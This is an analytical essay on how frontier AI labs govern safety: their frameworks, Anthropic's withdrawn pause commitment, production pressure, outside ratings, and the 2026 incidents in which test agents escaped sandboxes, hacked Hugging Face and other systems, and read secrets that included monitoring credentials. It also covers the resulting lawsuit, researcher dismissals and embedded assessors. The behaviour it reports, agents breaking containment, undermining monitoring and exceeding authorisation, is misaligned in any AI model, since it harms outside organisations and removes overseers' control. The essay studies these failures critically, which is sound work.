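OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research group with no product. Its first systems learned to play video games, and a mistake in this work could waste money but was unlikely to hurt anyone. Ten years later, OpenAI and its main rivals, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were selling systems and could not rule out that these would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Their mandate came from founders who wanted to build AI that could match people at most kinds of work, and from investors who expected to profit from it, rather than from any government.

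The labs grew quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. By that summer, OpenAI could lose track of more than 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) in its own tests.

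### What the labs said about their own models

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on whether someone could use the model to make something like COVID: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Two months later OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. Both companies required proof of safety rather than proof of danger, as SUBSAFE does.

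Another danger is that AI systems may speed up the development of more powerful ones beyond anyone's ability to check them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In June it announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself.

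### Who sets the limit, tests the model and decides

The labs' main safety structure is a published framework that sets out which safeguards each level of capability requires. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, staff test whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. If it could, the model has reached the "High" threshold, and OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

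METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts cover only what the companies had written down, and a written condition can be too vague to make a company halt either one.

The labs also gave specific people and committees a role in release decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns much of the work to a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of the company's directors and own no shares in it.

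| Task | Anthropic, from February 2026 | OpenAI, from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust | OpenAI's staff, with approval of the underlying threats by its internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Running the tests | Anthropic's own specialists, with some outside testers | OpenAI's own specialists, with some outside testers |
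| Reviewing the results | Other Anthropic staff, and an outside reviewer in a few cases | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Deciding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, whom a committee of the board can overrule |

At both companies the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, has the main say in whether a model is safe enough. In mid-2026 none of the AI labs had an independent technical authority like SUBSAFE's, which can refuse to waive a standard whatever the schedule. The closest equivalent was Anthropic's rule that the board and the trust must also approve any decision based largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

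A committee also works only if everyone waits for its approval. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval, a former OpenAI researcher told The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

### Signs of production pressure

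The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. For a newer model, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. Automation can greatly speed up tests for known dangers, but it is less likely to replace the time testers need to find dangers that nobody had anticipated.

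Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short initial safety document about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental, but users already had access to the capabilities the document was meant to assess.

OpenAI's best-known broken promise was to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. OpenAI set up the team that month to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. That month the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny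 products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work into the rest of its research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

Naval Reactors also avoided a large separate safety department, which is an argument for integration. But Rickover's engineers answered to a director who could refuse to let a reactor run. If safety researchers join teams whose main task is to finish the next model, their work may get less computing power whenever the two compete for it.

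Staff who left OpenAI could not easily talk about what they had seen. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known of the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise. Anthropic also had some agreements of this kind, which it stopped enforcing that summer. Its policy now rules out agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

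In February 2026 the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had closed another team, Mission Alignment, and moved its six or seven members elsewhere. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The team had mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety than the end of Superalignment. The same month, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers responsible for safeguards had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week.

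Departures are weak evidence by themselves. If a lab has 300 people working on safety and a tenth of them leave each year, more than two will leave in an average month even if nothing is wrong. Leavers' accounts are more useful, especially when documents or colleagues confirm them, as they did with the computing power and the exit agreements.

### What Anthropic's pause commitment said

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which rose with a model's capabilities. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

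Anthropic's policy had an exception, which widened over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

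In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect its models from theft by sophisticated employees. It argued that very few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger at this level lay elsewhere. On 22 May it put the level 3 standard into effect for the first time.

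### What replaced it

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards, but most of the stronger ones it had planned, including protection against theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped the general commitment to pause and kept two narrower commitments to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, defined at first as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

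| Situation | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short and a careless rival is close behind | Pause, unless Anthropic invoked the exception | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards fall short and Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until there is a strong argument for safety or the lead is gone |
| Every rival at this level has strong safeguards | Pause if Anthropic's own fall short | Delay until Anthropic has matched them |
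| A rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | No specific rule | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The new policy is weakest when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind such a rival, but that facing this choice looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now relies mainly on public disclosure instead of the pause. It sets public safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must estimate the danger from all its public models and some internal ones and explain why the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from it that readers could not judge its conclusions.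 In April the company let the trust request a review at other times and approve the choice of reviewer. It also made clear that it could still choose to pause.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. If the evidence leaves, say, a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a company that must show its model is safe has to stop, but it is unlikely to persuade a government or a rival to stop too.

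Second, the American government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

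Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason for it. He expected people to assess risks more honestly if an unwelcome answer no longer had such drastic consequences. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced the company to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

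This is a serious argument, and aviation's leniency towards pilots who report their own mistakes gives it some support. But a pilot's report doesn't determine whether a damaged aircraft may take off. Anthropic wanted more honest assessments, and it got them partly by removing the main consequence an assessment could have. It could instead have given the assessment to people with nothing to lose from a pause, as SUBSAFE tries to do. Anthropic said, however, that no well-established organisation existed to do even the outside reviews it wanted.

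### The critics' answer

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that withdrawing the commitment in advance was better than quietly breaking it later, but objected that people had relied on it. In an earlier online exchange, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had gained goodwill from this belief, and thought outsiders should now trust its other commitments less.

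Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but said the company had always been free to revise the policy. The policy's text did allow this. But a commitment that the company can withdraw when it becomes expensive gives little protection against production pressure, because that is when the pressure is greatest.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new reports, particularly on models that the company uses only internally. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for every model above a certain level. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments and publish nothing in return. OpenAI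 had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so each lab can cite the others as its reason for going ahead.

### Normalisation of deviance or an open change of policy

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay from 2026, accuses Anthropic of the normalisation of deviance and compares it to NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. Its best example is that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the same model. A model with harmful aims could have distorted its own results that way. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and acknowledged the risk in its published report on the model. The essay claims that nobody independently checked the affected software, but offers no evidence beyond that report.

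The essay also says that Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3, and failed to do so. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that the company had withdrawn this promise two months earlier, so it was following its rules at the time only because it had changed them.

The February 2026 rewrite does not fit Vaughan's term well. NASA's managers came to see O-ring damage as acceptable because earlier shuttles had survived it. Anthropic announced that it was lowering a standard for reasons of competition, politics and cost. It did not argue that its models must be safe because nothing had gone wrong. Openness alone does not distinguish the two cases, since NASA also recorded its decisions in formal reviews. The reasoning differs, because Anthropic's managers knew they were giving something up and did so under production pressure.

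Some of the smaller changes are closer to what happened at NASA. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of others, and had not shown in one area that its models were a safe distance below the threshold. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin. It argued reasonably that a three-month deadline led to rushed tests, but it was still loosening standards it had failed to meet.

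The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has also moved. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If human researchers alone would now advance at half their former speed and AI made up the difference, the company would depend heavily on its models, but they would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend gives less cause to expect a sudden jump.

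The Risk Reports will make normalisation of deviance easier to recognise if it sets in. A warning sign would be a report showing that the lab accepted a weaker safeguard mainly because the previous model caused no visible harm under it.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the labs in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company got better than a D in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

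SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the companies' frameworks with ordinary risk management in other industries. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but it placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both organisations relied heavily on the same published documents, so their agreement on the leaders is weaker evidence than it looks.

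Both ratings came before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so their scores for its framework apply to a policy that no longer exists. The ratings also favour companies that publish a lot. A lab can lose marks for admitting a weakness that another lab does not disclose, and a good document doesn't show what staff do when a release is late. Nobody had yet graded the AI labs from the inside, as INPO grades nuclear plants, and there had been too few serious accidents to test whether labs with higher grades were less risky.

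## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the reforms that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They downloaded private code and accessed passwords and other credentials. Nobody was hurt, but The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* calls it "the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system to date". The incident led to investigations, a lawsuit and promises of reform, much as the accidents at BP and Boeing had.

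OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, both safety research organisations, published a separate report after OpenAI let them examine its internal records. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives METR's main figures. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

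### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, explain that for these tests the company had disabled the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, including the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. It had a good reason, since testers can't measure a model's full ability if the model keeps refusing to try. But without those safeguards, OpenAI relied almost entirely on the isolated environment, or "sandbox", to contain the agents.

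OpenAI also ran models under test on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, according to Reuters reporting summarised by The Decoder. The company often ran many tests at once, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data the tests produced.

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. It could probably have kept some of that protection without spoiling the test. Testers need to let a model act freely to find out what it can do, but a monitor that only alerts staff does not restrict the model.

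### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several warnings in the seven weeks before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models under test reached the internet, and an internal team noticed | Let the testing continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents exchanging messages without permission | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
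| Early July | The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service | Staff investigated and restricted the service, but did not see how large the problem was |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not connect the attack with its own tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published an account of the attack | Still did not know that its models were responsible |
| 18 and 19 July | Employees found clues in internal logs | Began to trace the attack to its own agents |

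The breach began 46 days after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the June alert. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The company added that it was judging with hindsight, which is a fair excuse for the outage but a weaker one for late May, when its staff saw models using the internet without being allowed access to it.

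Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the breach. Its report includes a section on how the company detected and investigated the behaviour. In the Reuters timeline, OpenAI employees searched the logs only after Hugging Face had gone public, and the two companies did not speak until about 20 July. California's attorney general writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In all of these accounts, Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It had already called in the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

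At least three groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem: the internal team in May, the on-call staff in June and the people who dealt with the outage. If the on-call staff did not know what the team had seen a month earlier, this was structural secrecy, and better reporting lines might have prevented the breach. If they knew and considered it harmless, it looks more like the normalisation of deviance, and another report would probably not have changed their minds. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them". This resembles NASA's habit of repairing foam damage between flights, but one employee's remark is weak evidence of how the whole company thought.

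OpenAI's report does little to settle the question. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report contains essentially nothing about what employees were thinking. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, questioned Thiokol's engineers and managers one by one about a single evening. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that employees made a safety decision at each step, including how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing after a partial repair. It argues that OpenAI's non-profit parent must answer for those decisions, because the attorneys general secured commitments during the company's restructuring that the parent would keep control over safety.

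Testing continued while employees searched the logs. Sabin reports that on 19 July agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Rasmussen had warned that layers of defence often depend on one another, and here a failure of the sandbox also endangered the system that should have raised the alarm. One lesson in OpenAI's report is that controls should be independent of one another.

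The investigation also found that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour, because it had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by methods their instructions did not allow. A stronger sandbox does not correct this problem. The bonus formula at Texas City had the same weakness, and it led managers to neglect work that no longer counted towards bonuses.

### Other labs and slow disclosure

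Other labs soon reported their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing, and Google has also made a disclosure.

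Some of the labs had used the same testing contractor. Sharing one can improve safety if the contractor passes on what it learns, as INPO does for nuclear plants. But one mistake in the contractor's test setup can also affect several labs at once, and their tests are less independent than they look.

The timing of a lab's incident reports is a better guide to how dangerous the lab is than the number of reports, since any count of near misses is a poor measure of danger. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, companies often disclosed AI breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

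Late disclosure can harm people outside the lab. Australia was late to learn that an agent had got into the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Until a government hears of such a breach, it can't check which records are affected or change its passwords. On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This is the right default because the staff who see an odd event first are often the least able to tell how serious it is. The rules still let OpenAI decide what counts as an incident.

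### California's lawsuit

State officials began to investigate within weeks. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent one in September. On 16 November Bonta sued the company in San Francisco. Reuters describes the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has tested any of the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the breach on a culture at OpenAI "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming to run such tests under strict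 control. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details.

OpenAI denies that it has something to hide. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the models' behaviour. He said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had found.

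The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests but 0.008% in a million. The term in the complaint is "losses of control", while Bonta's office has also called them "cyber incidents", which sounds more serious. Some may have been brief and harmless. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date, cause and harm of each one, but according to the complaint it has refused to give even the state that much detail. However, making a company's own tally of near misses the headline figure in a lawsuit against it gives other labs a reason to count fewer.

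OpenAI's own report supports the allegation that the company missed warning signs but does not establish why. Records of the decisions in May and June would be much better evidence about its culture than the breach is. If they show that staff wanted to stop a test and managers refused because a model was late, Bonta's case would resemble the one against BP at Texas City, where investigators found written orders to cut costs. If on-call staff merely misread an alert, poor training or understaffing would explain the mistake as well as culture would. Pusateri's point about the other labs does not settle whether culture was the cause, because those labs compete with OpenAI and work under the same production pressure.

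TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California wants financial penalties and a court order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition law and on the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger or disrupt the community. Legislators wrote neither with AI in mind, so a judge will first have to decide how far they apply to it. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

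### Training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI first responded by stopping some of its work. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and delayed a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra started reaching selected customers on 3 September, eight days after OpenAI published its report on the breach. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

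In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Press reports differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India cited an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September, after all the summer's repairs, while the Associated Press cited agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

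As with the stand-downs at the CDC and the Army, the lasting value of these pauses depends on what changes before work restarts and who judges whether restarting is safe. OpenAI made that judgement itself each time. The September incident suggests that the two-week pause in August was too short.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a product in a very competitive market. But customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous and also worked well.

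### Safety cases and security staff

OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like SUBSAFE's certificates, it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

The requirement applies earlier than most of the labs' older rules, which dealt mainly with release. The model that did most of the hacking in July was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check before release would have come too late or not at all. A safety case for the tests would have depended on the claim that the sandbox could contain the agents. By late May, OpenAI staff had seen evidence against that claim. The reform will work only if such evidence reaches the people who write and approve the safety case, and if those people are required to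 reopen it when the evidence changes.

In its August report, OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response, which should make it harder for three groups to handle parts of the same problem separately. It also promised to isolate tests more tightly, improve alerts and regularly run automated attacks on its own defences. It moved staff to security work and gave more computing power to monitoring models' written reasoning (their chain of thought).

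That monitoring is useful while models reason in words that people can follow, and several OpenAI researchers have warned that it may not last. The transferred staff also need time to learn unfamiliar systems, and their old teams have to manage without them. OpenAI has enough money to hire replacements, but Los Alamos found that, even with money, it could not quickly replace people who knew where the hazards were.

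### The White House accord and the audit laws

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls and to let outsiders assess them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have some effect, because journalists and legislators can hold the companies to a public promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its embedded assessors.

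California and Illinois have turned to audit laws, which they can enforce. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters, but legislators were still debating it in November.

How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who sees only finished models and the lab's own test results is in much the same position as the laboratories that trusted Dugway's certificates. To find a problem like the one in May, the auditor would need to see internal research models, monitoring alerts and records of what staff did about them. Existing law is also weak on internal models. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for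 the attack.

### Three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had worked on the breach investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, in which he says he was "told verbally" that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes these warnings were the real reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which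 he denies. He called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that the company told The Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI's written policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns.

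Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from the same people. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI punished him simply for speaking. But if the three had seriously mishandled secrets, OpenAI could have told them in writing what they had done without telling the public.

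Whoever is right, the safest course for a researcher who has to talk to outside investigators is now to say as little as possible. The researcher knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over such contacts, but does not know what they did that was not allowed. Aviation's confidential reporting system avoids this problem because pilots know in advance which reports can lead to the loss of their licence.

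In a letter of 8 October, the three urged OpenAI's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. They feared the company would back away from its promise to let assessors in. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to keep the promise.

### What the embedded assessors may see

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI lab with access to internal models, data and staff. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit such assessors, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised them "employee-like access".

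OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued. Mowshowitz considers them credible partners and sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
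| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It asked for a broader survey, and the two sides have not yet settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

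These investigations are substantial, and the assessors will see material that outsiders normally don't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will read the models' raw reasoning, many records of earlier tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

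Employees, however, can usually talk to colleagues without asking permission, while Apollo's team can talk only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

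Limiting assessors to approved contacts is a serious restriction. Suppose that 1,000 people work on the models, five of them know of a particular problem, and the assessors may talk to 30. If OpenAI picked the 30 at random, there would be about a 14% chance of including at least one of the five. In practice it will pick people who know the subject, which should improve the odds. But managers could leave out the people most likely to complain, and the assessors would have no easy way to notice. OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to others.

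Access to internal messages matters for a similar reason. An assessor who could read them in late May might have learned that a team had seen models on the internet, even without knowing whom to ask. Assessors who receive only selected files can check OpenAI's claims, but they are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to show them.

Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Security is a reasonable ground for some of this control, particularly since OpenAI's own agents have just read hundreds of its secrets. But the same control would let OpenAI refuse a request because the findings might be embarrassing.

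The publication terms give some protection against this. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete findings. These terms make it harder to hide a refusal, but readers still won't learn what the assessors would have found if OpenAI had agreed to the request.

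The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger gap. An internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar danger in another such model before its release, the committee would hear of it but the public would not, so the people whose systems the model might attack would have to rely on OpenAI to act.

Payment and the prospect of future business can also compromise an assessor's independence. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and offices. Goodfire's independence is less clear. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. Such work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to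 consulting than to independent inspection.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though Mowshowitz regards that check as the main purpose of an embedded assessor. California's complaint alleges that the company broke those rules. An assessor with a wider brief could help establish whether it did, and whether it is still doing so.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair reason to start with short pilots, but a less convincing explanation of why they fall so far short of Altman's promise. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls that during his last week, outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access, and none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable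 to "employee-level" access. But the researchers' worst fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut its ties with METR, had not come true by November.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made its promise first and in stronger terms, since Amodei committed the company without waiting for rivals. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field by suggesting that leading labs might be closer to AI that builds its own successors.

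METR's report on Anthropic examined a question that matters for the whole company's risk, whereas OpenAI's agreement with METR for its first phase covers one training run. METR also published an answer that was inconvenient for Anthropic's reputation as the cautious lab. But a good report on one question does not prove employee-level access, and NPR cites this one as an example of what outside evaluators could already contribute before the new programmes. Anthropic's assessors would provide better evidence if they said which requests the company had refused, as Transluce has promised to do.

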